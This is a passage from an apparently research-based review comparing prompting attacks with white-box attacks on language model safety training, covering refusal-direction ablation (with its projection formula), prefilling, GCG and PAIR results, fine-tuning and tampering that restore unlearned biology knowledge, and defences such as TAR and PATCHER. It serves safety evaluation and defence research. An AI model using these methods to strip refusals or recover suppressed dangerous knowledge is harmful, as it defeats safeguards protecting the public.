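Suppose the developer applied Qi and colleagues' remedy and the same internal change still worked 80% of the time. Prefilling would then succeed at most 4.5% of the time. If it remained the testers' best black-box method, the gap would rise from 23 to more than 75 points, even though the safety training now extended further into the answer and was no weaker anywhere else. Someone who took a wide gap as a sign of shallow training would conclude that the model had got worse.

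A provider can produce the same effect by not offering prefilling. Outside testers then have one fewer way to raise the black-box score, so the gap they measure partly depends on which features the provider offers. A report of the gap should therefore state whether the testers could prefill and how long the prefilled text was.

### One direction among thousands

The best-known evidence that refusal depends on a few internal features comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024). They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, and found that refusal in each model depends largely on one direction in the activations.

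The geometry is simple. The activations at one place in a model form a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Take the average point for a set of harmful requests, μ, and the average for a set of harmless ones, ν. The difference between them,

r = μ − ν

is an arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one. Dividing r by its own length gives an arrow of length 1, written r̂. To remove this direction from an activation x, one subtracts the part of x that lies along it:

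x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

In two dimensions, let r̂ be (0.6, 0.8) and x be (5, 5). The part of x along r̂ has length 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so x′ is (5, 5) − (4.2, 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to r̂. In a real model, x has thousands of dimensions, and the operation removes only its component along r̂, leaving the rest unchanged.

The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests before Arditi and colleagues removed the direction. Afterwards they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers instead. When the researchers added the direction to the activations for harmless requests, the models began to refuse those too. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The first result shows that the models' usual refusals depend on the direction, and the second shows that the direction can cause a refusal where there was no reason for one.

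Other abilities barely changed. In the largest model of each family, scores on standard tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics rose or fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. But scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this is because its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes come close to subjects that models are trained to refuse.

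Their results can also be compared directly with prompting on the same 159 harmful requests. PAIR is a black-box attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies. The table gives success rates with each model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message), and the difference is calculated using PAIR as the black-box attack.

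| Model | Direction removed | PAIR | Difference in points | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 7.5% | +15.1 | 34.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 15.0% | −8.1 | 28.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 7.5% | −3.1 | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 58.0% | +21.2 | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 51.5% | +32.8 | 83.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 54.5% | +23.5 | not available |

On the two larger Llama-2 models, PAIR, a prompting attack, did better than removing the refusal direction. The system prompt explains much of this. Without it, removing the direction succeeded in 61% to 80% of cases on the three Llama-2 models. A black-box tester with an open model can leave out the system prompt too, so a fair comparison would need PAIR's score without it. The 72-point difference on the smallest model isn't a fair measure of the gap, because it uses PAIR's score with the system prompt.

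Whether the gap is positive or negative also depends on how GCG is classified. GCG changes only the prompt, but the attacker chooses that prompt using gradients computed inside the model. If GCG counts as white-box elicitation, the gap is positive for all three Llama-2 models, at 13 to 29 points. If it counts as a prompting attack, the gap is negative for all three and reaches −32 points for the largest model.

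### How much of refusal one direction carries

Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and don't claim to know what the direction represents, which might be refusal, harm or danger. Later work points to more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Adding any of them had much the same effect on behaviour, but removing them left other components of refusal behind.

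Recognising harm also seems to be partly separate from refusing. In gpt-oss, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the direction for harmful content and the one for refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found that a model may still register a request as harmful after a prompting attack has suppressed its refusal, which fits the probe results of Zhang and colleagues. It seems that one direction is often enough to switch off most refusals, but that this mainly disables the model's response to harm, and much less its recognition of harm.

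Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that refusals of many different requests depend on so little because the refusals in the training data have the repetitive openings that Qi and colleagues noticed. If every refusal begins with the same word, every example pushes the model's activations in roughly the same direction. Labunets measures this concentration with stable rank, which is the total squared size of the activation changes divided by their squared size along the strongest direction. A value of 1 means that all the changes lie along one line. For the opening words, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common opening. It is 1 if all refusals start alike and 16 if they are divided equally among 16 openings.

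In OLMo-2-1B, a small model with public checkpoints from each stage of training, the activation changes that accompany refusal had a stable rank of about 1 to 3 across 60 harmful prompts. Labunets then fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different opening words. Copies trained on more varied openings had a higher stable rank and lost fewer refusals when Labunets removed a single direction. The base model had no working refusal direction, but the model had one after supervised fine-tuning, so the weakness in this case came with the training. The experiment suggests that refusal training's concentration on the first few words of an answer and its dependence on a few features may have a common cause. However, one model of this size can't establish a general rule, and Labunets tested only the removal of a single direction and doubts that varied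 openings alone would be a complete defence.

### Attempts to spread refusal out

If refusal is fragile because it is concentrated, a developer might introduce safety earlier or spread it across more of the network. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested the first idea in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*. They used a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had released versions with different safety measures in the pretraining data. These included filtering out unsafe text, rewriting it as educational material, labelling it with tags and adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses. The researchers removed an estimated refusal direction from each version and gave it 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests.

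The version that combined all the measures lost the fewest refusals when the direction was removed. The version that used only filtering and rewriting refused harmful requests most often before the removal, so a test with ordinary prompts would have ranked it first, but many of its refusals disappeared afterward.

The null results from Agnihotri and colleagues are harder to interpret. They found that a Qwen3 model lost no refusals, but in a later study, removing a refusal direction was very effective against Qwen-3-4B. The way Agnihotri and colleagues estimated the direction may partly explain the difference. By their description, they first took the activations for harmful and harmless requests and subtracted each group's own average. This removes the difference between the two averages, which Arditi and colleagues used, so where a model kept refusing, the test may have removed the wrong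 direction.

The later study, *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026), tries to spread refusal across more of the network. It identifies the units on which refusal depends most and switches them off a few at a time, while training the model to keep refusing without them. At the end it switches them all back on. The table shows how harmful the answers were after the refusal direction was removed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average success rate of ten black-box attacks.

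| Model | Direction removed, before | After hardening | Black-box attacks, before | After hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.80 | 0.08 | 42% | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.05 | 48% | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.57 | 0.30 | 53% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.70 | 0.09 | 69% | 27% |

The two kinds of score use different scales, so subtracting one from the other would not give a gap. Both fell, and blanket refusal doesn't explain the drop, since refusals of harmless questions rose only for Gemma, from 2% to 4%. A rival method, Deep Refusal, protected Llama-3-8B almost as well against removal of the direction, but made it refuse 48% of the harmless questions. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko excluded attacks that fine-tune the model, so their results don't show whether the hardened refusals would survive further training.

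A model trained to withstand one internal change may not withstand another. In *Moving the Safety Barrier*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) switched off units important for safety and collected the harmful requests that a model then answered. They trained the model to refuse these requests with the units active again but frozen, so that other parts of the network had to learn the refusals. For Qwen2.5-7B, switching off such units after training produced 26 harmful answers to 313 requests, compared with 279 for the original model. An activation-based attack not used in the training still produced 291, compared with 299 originally. On Llama-3.2-3B, the same attack produced 37 harmful answers after training, down from 133. How much the training appears to deepen Qwen's safety therefore depends on which attack is used to test it.

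The training method matters as well as the training data. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models of 8 to 9 billion weights by three methods: imitating example answers, imitating answers that first reason about whether the request is harmful, and learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In Llama and Qwen, training with reasoning made the refusal signal build up gradually through the layers, while the other two methods made it peak in the middle layers. The models trained on pairs gave the fewest harmful answers on one standard test, at most 3.8% of its harmful requests, but they also refused about a third of a set of harmless questions.

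Nguyen and colleagues want refusal to be spread out, to leave other abilities intact and to be correctable by small edits, but none of the methods achieved all three. The first and third aims conflict, because if a developer can fix a model's excessive refusals with a small internal edit, someone else may be able to remove its justified refusals in much the same way.

### Unnatural internal states

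All of this evidence comes from interfering with a model, which may be a poor guide to how the model normally works. Removing or adding a direction may push the activations into states that no text would produce, and the model's behaviour there could be a product of the interference. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes how this can happen through "hidden pathways", parts of a network that are inactive in natural states but influence behaviour when an intervention moves the activations elsewhere. An experimenter may then get the expected behaviour by a route that the model never otherwise uses. The same paper finds that other departures from natural states are harmless, so an unnatural state is reason to check a result but not enough to dismiss it.

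This objection matters little when estimating the risk from stolen weights, because a thief doesn't care whether the state that gives them a working answer is natural. It matters much more for conclusions about how refusal works in ordinary use, or about what the model tends to do when nobody has altered it.

Interventions can damage a model's general abilities. When Nguyen and colleagues steered a version of Llama towards refusal, its accuracy on a set of general knowledge questions fell from 35.5% to 16.5% and then, with stronger steering, to zero. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model was no longer answering properly. Gemma's accuracy hardly changed under the same steering, so damage has to be checked separately for each model. Removing a direction seems to do less damage than adding one, and Arditi and colleagues report nearly unchanged test scores, which is evidence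 against general damage in their models. Those scores don't rule out a hidden pathway, because a model could keep all its other abilities and still stop refusing through an unusual mechanism.

A more direct control is to measure how far the intervention moves the activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for a different behaviour, a model's stated confidence in its answers. The altered activations stayed within the range that occurs naturally across thousands of trials. Equally large shifts at the neighbouring token had a markedly different effect on stated confidence, so general disruption could not explain the result. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) also measures how far each kind of steering pushes a model from its usual states, and *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation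 and Behavior* (2026) steers along paths that stay among natural activations instead of in a straight line. Experiments on refusal would be more convincing if they routinely included such checks.

For refusal, the best answer to the objection comes from an experiment that did not alter the model's internals. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B refused and appended a string designed to defeat its refusals. Activations along the refusal direction dropped to about the level of harmless requests, whereas a random string of the same length left them high. Text alone can therefore suppress the refusal direction, and the model stops refusing when this happens. Part of the cause was a shift in attention, as components that normally attend to the harmful instruction attended to the added string instead. The experiment used only one string and one small model, though, and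 the string was very odd text.

An intervention may also change properties other than the one it targets. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that steering intended for another property can alter refusal because the two directions overlap, which matters for attempts to steer a model's awareness of being tested. Similarly, a direction calculated from harmful and harmless requests could also encode subject matter or tone. Comparing its effect with the effects of random directions of the same size, and of directions for unrelated properties, would show how much of it is specific to refusal.

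When Dashtbani and Dmitrienko repaired the weakness that internal attacks exploit, black-box attacks also became much less successful on all four of their models. If the objection were right and the weakness existed only in artificial states, repairing it should not have helped against prompts. But the repair included extra training on safe and unsafe answers, which might have helped against prompts by itself. In a control on Gemma, that training alone lowered the success score of an attack that switches units off from 0.71 to 0.52, compared with 0.23 for the full method. The control did not cover the prompting attacks, so the extra training may account for much of the improvement there.

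## Fine-tuning attacks and what they predict

When Dashtbani and Dmitrienko repaired an internal weakness in refusal, their models also became harder to defeat with prompts. If models with one kind of weakness usually have the other, testers could use white-box results to estimate how well a model will resist prompts that nobody has written yet. White-box testing would then be useful even for models whose weights never leave the company's servers. Che and colleagues tested this idea most directly.

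### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

All 65 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights. Che and colleagues made 64 of them by applying eight unlearning methods to suppress the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and saving eight versions from each training run. The other was a public release of a model trained with TAR, one of the eight methods.

Representation rerouting trains the model to send its activations somewhere unrelated when a dangerous topic comes up. ELM trains it to imitate a model that never learned the subject. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the suppression will survive real ones.

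Each model faced five prompting attacks and six tampering attacks. The prompting attacks were a text written by hand, a text that another language model repeatedly improved, and three automatic searches for effective strings. Two of the tampering attacks perturbed the model's activations, one deleted its least important weights, and three fine-tuned it. One fine-tuning attack used harmless encyclopedia text, and the other two used biology papers. Every attack had to take the same form for all the questions, so it could not succeed by forcing a particular answer.

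The table shows how accurately the most successful version from each method answers the WMDP biology questions, where guessing gives about 25%. The last column is a rating of the model's answers in ordinary conversation.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompting attack | Best tampering attack | Gap in points | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | −4 | 7.8 |
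| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 40 | 1.3 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 38 | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 35 | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 33 | 7.6 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 32 | 7.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 25 | 7.1 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 23 | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 7 | 1.2 |

The prompting attacks include GCG and a similar method, AutoPrompt, which both need the model's gradients. If these two attacks were excluded, the gaps would be at least as wide.

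For seven of the eight methods, the best tampering attack scored 23 to 40 points higher than the best prompt. With representation rerouting, the best prompt raised the model's accuracy barely above guessing, while the best tampering attack brought it most of the way back to the original model's score. A single fine-tuning update raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, but this doesn't show whether the training recovers knowledge or teaches it.

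The original model has no gap because nobody had trained it to hide this knowledge. The best attacks still moved its accuracy by 1 to 5 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. TAR's gap of 7 points is therefore hardly distinguishable from no gap.

That would be impressive if the TAR model still worked. Che and colleagues combine the two considerations in an unlearning score:

score = [(drop in dangerous knowledge) − (drop in general ability)] / (largest possible drop in dangerous knowledge)

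General ability is a weighted average of conversation (half) and two multiple-choice tests (a quarter each). A score of 1 means that the model guesses on dangerous questions but keeps all of its general ability. For TAR, dangerous knowledge fell by 0.42 and general ability by 0.38, a difference of 0.04. Dangerous knowledge could have fallen by at most 0.45, from 0.70 to the 0.25 expected from guessing, so the score is 0.04 / 0.45, or 0.09. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the TAR model still got 54%, compared with the original's 64%, so a tester who used only MMLU would have missed most of the damage.

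Representation rerouting had the highest unlearning score, 0.96, followed by ELM at 0.95. Yet tampering brought ELM's accuracy back to the original model's 71%. The score uses accuracy before any attack, so a method can score well by hiding knowledge without removing it.

### From tampering to unseen prompts

To find out how the attacks relate to one another, Che and colleagues tabulated how much each of the 11 attacks raised the accuracy of each of the 65 models. They then used principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted combinations of the columns that reproduce most of the table. Three combinations accounted for 89% of the variation. If the attacks had varied equally and independently, three would have accounted for 3/11, or about 27%.

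A model's results under different attacks are therefore clearly related, but this alone doesn't show that results under tampering predict results under prompting. The prompting attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, so several columns carried nearly the same information. The most important of the three combinations mainly separated fine-tuning on biology papers from all the other attacks.

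The results of the milder tampering attacks correlated most closely with those of the prompting attacks. Models that recovered more knowledge after pruning, harmless fine-tuning or a disturbance to their activations also tended to reveal more when prompted. Fine-tuning on biology papers was a stronger attack, but it is less useful for ranking models because it defeats nearly all of them. In the table above, the best tampering scores for seven of the eight methods lie between 57% and 71%, although the methods differ considerably under prompting attacks.

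Strong fine-tuning is more useful as a cautious estimate. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompting attacks. For a harder test, the UK government's AI Security Institute supplied a private prompting attack that only its own researchers on the team could see. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

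These counts overstate how reliable the estimate is. The eight versions saved from a training run resemble one another, so the evidence is closer to eight independent cases than to 65. Che and colleagues acknowledge that their data points are not independent and don't treat their significance figures as formal tests. The estimate also failed more often against the private attack, even though that was a single attack and the earlier comparison used the best of five. A stronger prompting attack might beat fine-tuning even more often.

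A cautious estimate is most useful when it is low. If the best fine-tuning attack gets a model to only 30%, a developer has some reason to think that no prompt will do much better. The 66% for representation rerouting is less informative, because the best possible prompt may reach 66% or only slightly more than the 28% already found.

Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering results help predict how well the most successful prompting attack would do against a model. They used linear regression, which predicts an unknown score from a weighted sum of known ones. For each unlearning method, they fitted the weights on all the other models, then predicted the results for the models trained with that method. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 using only prompting attacks and 0.83 when tampering attacks were also allowed. Squaring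 these correlations gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, about 59% and 69%.

Part of this improvement may come from having more predictors to choose from. By Che and colleagues' description, both figures are for the best-performing set of attacks, and the sets considered for the second figure include all those considered for the first, so allowing tampering could not have made the result worse. With one prompting attack held out, there are 5 ways to choose four of the remaining prompting attacks and 330 ways to choose four of all the remaining attacks, and some of those 330 will do well by luck. But GCG and AutoPrompt, the two strongest prompting attacks, correlated at 0.88, so holding out either one still left a similar attack among the predictors. A truly new attack might not resemble any of the predictors, and Che and colleagues think tampering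 results would add more in that case.

Tampering attacks did not consistently help predict the average success of prompting attacks, which other prompting attacks predicted best. The results also did not carry over well to the UK AI Security Institute's private test of dangerous biology, where scores correlated with WMDP scores at 0.64. After Che and colleagues accounted for that correlation, most tampering attacks did little to improve predictions of how a model would do on the private test. The exceptions were pruning and harmless fine-tuning.

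### Models trained to refuse

The evidence is thinner for training a model to refuse, which is what most safety training does. Che and colleagues tested nine existing versions of the same Llama model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one to comply with everything. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompting attacks on all eight models trained to refuse, but not on the compliant model, which had no refusals to remove.

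There was no clear correlation between tampering and the five prompting attacks. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. With nine models, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, so a real but moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected.

Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs, gave a different result. Its success correlated with that of the tampering attacks, but they generally did not beat it. For refusal, then, fine-tuning gave a cautious estimate of how well ordinary prompting attacks work, but could still underestimate the best ones.

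*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found the same ordering on other models. It scored harmful answers with StrongREJECT, on a scale from 0 to 1. Several strong prompting attacks stayed below 0.6 on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models tested. Jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model to be susceptible to a particular prompting trick, reached 0.8 or more.

There is also reason to expect some connection between vulnerability to prompts and vulnerability to fine-tuning. Arditi and colleagues showed that a string of text can make a model stop refusing by suppressing its refusal direction. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) found that fine-tuning acts on much the same part of the model. As they fine-tuned a Llama model on ten harmful examples, harmful requests activated the small group of directions that had originally carried refusal less and less. The directions themselves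 also shifted, and the share of harmful answers rose in step. If prompts and fine-tuning both work by weakening the same signal, a model that loses it easily should be vulnerable to both. But fine-tuning doesn't always work this way. The uncensored DarkIdol model kept its refusal direction largely intact.

### Twenty-one models under stronger attacks

Che and colleagues used variants of a single model, so their results might not apply to other models. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. They used nine tampering attacks: eight fine-tuned the model, and one disturbed its internal representation of the text. For each combination of model and attack, they ran 40 trials to find the most damaging version of the attack.

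A version counted only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, fell by no more than a tenth. Without this rule, the search sometimes selected models that complied with every request but had little general knowledge. Under one unrestricted attack, Qwen3-8B's score on the test fell from 59% to 18%.

Even with the rule, the worst attack reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 on all 21 models. Its scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90 on models of 7 to 8 billion weights with no special defence. Larger size gave no protection in a smaller set of trials, where one fine-tuning attack reached 0.93 on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, compared with 0.83 on the 8-billion version.

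Hossain and colleagues ran no prompting attacks, so their results cover only the white-box side of the comparison. The white-box scores are so similar that differences in the gap across undefended models of this size would come almost entirely from the black-box scores. A wide gap would mostly mean that a model resists prompts well.

A comparison of models before and after post-training shows how hard it is to generalise about how deep safety training goes. In the Qwen3 family, the post-trained models were generally less harmful after tampering than the base models. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained models were generally more harmful. Base and post-trained Llama models had similar refusal rates, but the post-trained models apparently gave better answers once they complied.

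### Training against tampering

A successful defence would keep both scores low and leave the model as capable as before. Hossain and colleagues tested seven defences for refusal on each of three models, and none succeeded. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left the average score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and the average attack score was still at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

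Some of these defences had been designed for weaker attacks, so Hossain and colleagues also tried a shorter fine-tuning attack with few harmful examples. Booster, once tuned for this attack, reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. They tuned two defences in all, and every version still scored 0.82 or more against the full-strength attack. A weak attack can therefore make safety training look deeper than a strong one would. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while independent testers find that the best defences resist several hundred.

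A defence against fine-tuning may also leave a model open to other attacks. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without fine-tuning them. One was trained with TAR and the other with SEAM, which sets harmful and harmless learning against each other, so that anyone who fine-tunes the model for harm also ruins its general ability. The researchers tried prefilling, removing a refusal direction, and both together. The table shows the share of harmful requests from one test set, BeaverTails, that the models answered under each attack, with the gap measured from prefilling.

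| Defence | Plain request | Prefilling | Direction removed, with or without prefilling | Gap in points | MMLU before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 13% | 20% | 86% | 66 | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 67 | 63.0% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 28% | 19 | 47.4% |

SEAM made the model refuse more often but did not narrow the gap. TAR narrowed it considerably but reduced general knowledge by 20 points. The white-box attack also had far more attempts, because removing the direction counted as a success if any of 96 variants worked on a request, while prefilling used one fixed opening. When Kuo and colleagues chose a single variant in advance, it succeeded on 58% of the requests for SEAM and 6% for TAR, which makes the gaps 52 and −3 points.

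Removing the direction succeeded more often against TAR in other tests. It worked on 62% of requests from another test set, AdvBench, and on 83% of BeaverTails requests in a separate experiment with a different set-up. Kuo and colleagues then trained models to refuse even with the direction removed, and added this training to TAR. With the two combined, fine-tuning succeeded 43% of the time and removing the direction 67%, compared with 77% and 99% for the undefended model. Used alone, the extra training helped against removing the direction but not against fine-tuning.

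The most promising of the refusal defences is PATCHER, from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). It simulates a long fine-tuning attack, records the total change in the weights, δ, and then trains the model to give safe answers both with and without that change:

loss = α L(w + δ) + (1 − α) L(w)

Here w stands for the model's weights, L measures how far the model is from giving the safe answers, and α sets how much the attacked version counts. Training can reuse the recorded change for many steps before running the attack again, which makes it practical to simulate long attacks.

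On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the standard fine-tuning attack got harmful answers to 18% of the AdvBench requests after PATCHER, compared with 56% after ordinary safety training. PATCHER did not reduce general knowledge. After fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples, the PATCHER model scored 42% on MMLU and the ordinary one 36%, though both scores are low, so there was little ability to lose. After PATCHER, the same attack still succeeded 56% of the time on Llama3-8B, and stronger fine-tuning raised the success rate on the small Qwen model to 72%.

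PATCHER is also a real example of a defence that widens the gap while making a model safer. The table gives the highest reported AdvBench results for the Qwen model.

| Safety training | Best prompting attack | Best fine-tuning attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 90.0% | −5.5 |
| PATCHER | 53.5% | 72.0% | 18.5 |

Both kinds of attack became less successful, but the gap grew because the defence helped more against prompts than against fine-tuning.

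Work on unlearning has made progress too. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) used a model with 7 billion weights, from which the unlearning method NPO had removed dangerous biology knowledge. Fine-tuning on 60 examples of the removed material brought its accuracy on WMDP questions to 63%. With the new defence added, accuracy after the same attack was 36%. The TAR model of Che and colleagues also ended at 36%, so this figure is hard to interpret without a measure of the model's general ability. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports both. Its defence, added to several unlearning methods, reduced how much knowledge fine-tuning restored, and the models' MMLU scores stayed about the same or improved.

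There may be a limit to what such training can achieve. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) derives theoretical limits on defences that work by slowing harmful fine-tuning, and recommends exploring cryptography and changes to the network's design instead. A company that keeps the weights has an easier task, because it controls how customers fine-tune the model. Asif and Amiri's method penalises changes along the refusal directions during fine-tuning. It kept harmful answers at about the original model's level while still allowing the model to learn new tasks. Someone who has downloaded the weights, however, can train without the penalty.

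For open models, the main alternative is to keep dangerous material out of pre-training, as O'Brien and colleagues did in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Filtering avoids the weakness that Kuo and colleagues identify in the refusal defences. Those defences assume that an attacker must teach the model something harmful, but the model usually knows it already.

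## Telling a suppressed ability from a newly taught one

A single fine-tuning update often sharply raised the scores of Che and colleagues' unlearned models. The update may have uncovered hidden knowledge, but fine-tuning can also teach a model new abilities. If the training examples supplied the missing ability, the gap comes from the test and doesn't show that the ability survived unlearning.

Scores alone can't show whether training uncovered a suppressed ability or taught a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that accuracy can improve with more examples in either case. The type of training doesn't settle the question either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have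 produced by itself. Testers therefore need a control, a comparison whose result would differ if the ability were new.

### A thin layer over old abilities

Much of the talk of safety training as a "wrapper" goes back to *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). Jain and colleagues used networks so small and simple that they knew exactly what each one had learned. One network learned to count how often the letter a appears in a string, with very little practice on b. They then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings that always contained one more b than a. The network could get these right by counting the a's, as before, and adding one.

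Gentle fine-tuning seems to have suppressed the model's ability to count a's by adding a small step, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. The fine-tuned model no longer reported the number of a's, but deleting 5 to 15 of its units brought much of that ability back, and a probe could still read the number from its activations.

They also retrained networks on the original task of counting a's, which they call reverse fine-tuning, and compared them with a control that had learned to count b's but never a's. Networks with plenty of earlier practice on b's counted a's well again within 100 to 1,000 steps. The network with the wrapper needed about 3,000, and the control needed 4,500 and larger adjustments at each step. The speed advantage over the control was therefore smallest for the network that the term "wrapper" was coined to describe.

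A second experiment used models that write stories for small children. Jain and colleagues used six different methods to train the models to stop writing plot twists, then retrained them to write twists again. The control had never seen a story with a twist before this retraining. Before the retraining, four of the six models still put twists in 31% to 69% of their stories, so the training had not changed their visible behaviour much. The other two started at the same rate as the control, so they are the fairest comparison. The table shows the share of stories with a twist, as judged by another language model.

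| Retraining steps | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained away, model A | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists trained away, model B | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Control, never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The control model, which was learning the ability for the first time, was clearly behind after 30 or 300 training steps but had caught up by 3,000. A tester who looked only at the final scores could not have told a recovered ability from a new one. Fast recovery is evidence of a hidden ability only if a model without the ability learns more slowly from the same training.

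### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Most real models have no such control. Nobody has a copy of Llama 3 that is identical except that it never read about viruses, so a tester who restores an unlearned subject in 50 training steps doesn't know whether teaching it from scratch would have taken many more.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by testing the model on facts it hadn't been retrained on. They collected facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts (628 questions) and tested it on the rest (157 questions). If accuracy on the untaught facts rises, the knowledge must still have been in the weights, because the retraining didn't supply it.

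This fits their strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the weights would have ended up no predictably different had the true year been 1949. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ stands for the weights before unlearning, U is the unlearning process and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

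Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers. The facts were years of twentieth-century events, general knowledge, and WMDP questions with the overlapping ones taken out. They measured success as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

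with both accuracies taken on the untaught facts. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as the unlearning had left the model's other knowledge nearly intact. More drastic unlearning didn't help much. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep to 25%, retraining still brought back high accuracy on the removed facts.

The ratio slightly overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the unlearned model would have regained 27.8 of the 35 points above guessing, or 79%, which is still most of the knowledge.

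To check that retraining on some facts did not teach a model the others, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birthdays. After training on some of the birthdays, a model that had never seen any of them before scored at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above guessing. The researchers could run this check only on invented facts, so for real facts they had to rely on their judgment that the questions were independent.

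Deeb and Roger also taught the birthdays to a model by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning. Unexpectedly, two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate below 35%. Guessing alone would give at least 25%, so these methods had erased most of what the model knew. Facts that a model learns late seem much easier to remove than facts from pre-training, so a developer who tests unlearning on recently added facts will probably overestimate how well it works.

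A high recovery rate is strong evidence that knowledge was hidden, but a low rate doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts would not necessarily reveal the others. But when Deeb and Roger built a model that concealed certain birthdays while still giving others from the same set, retraining raised its accuracy on the concealed ones from 35% to 83%. Their method doesn't work for skills, because relearning half of programming also teaches a good deal about the other half.

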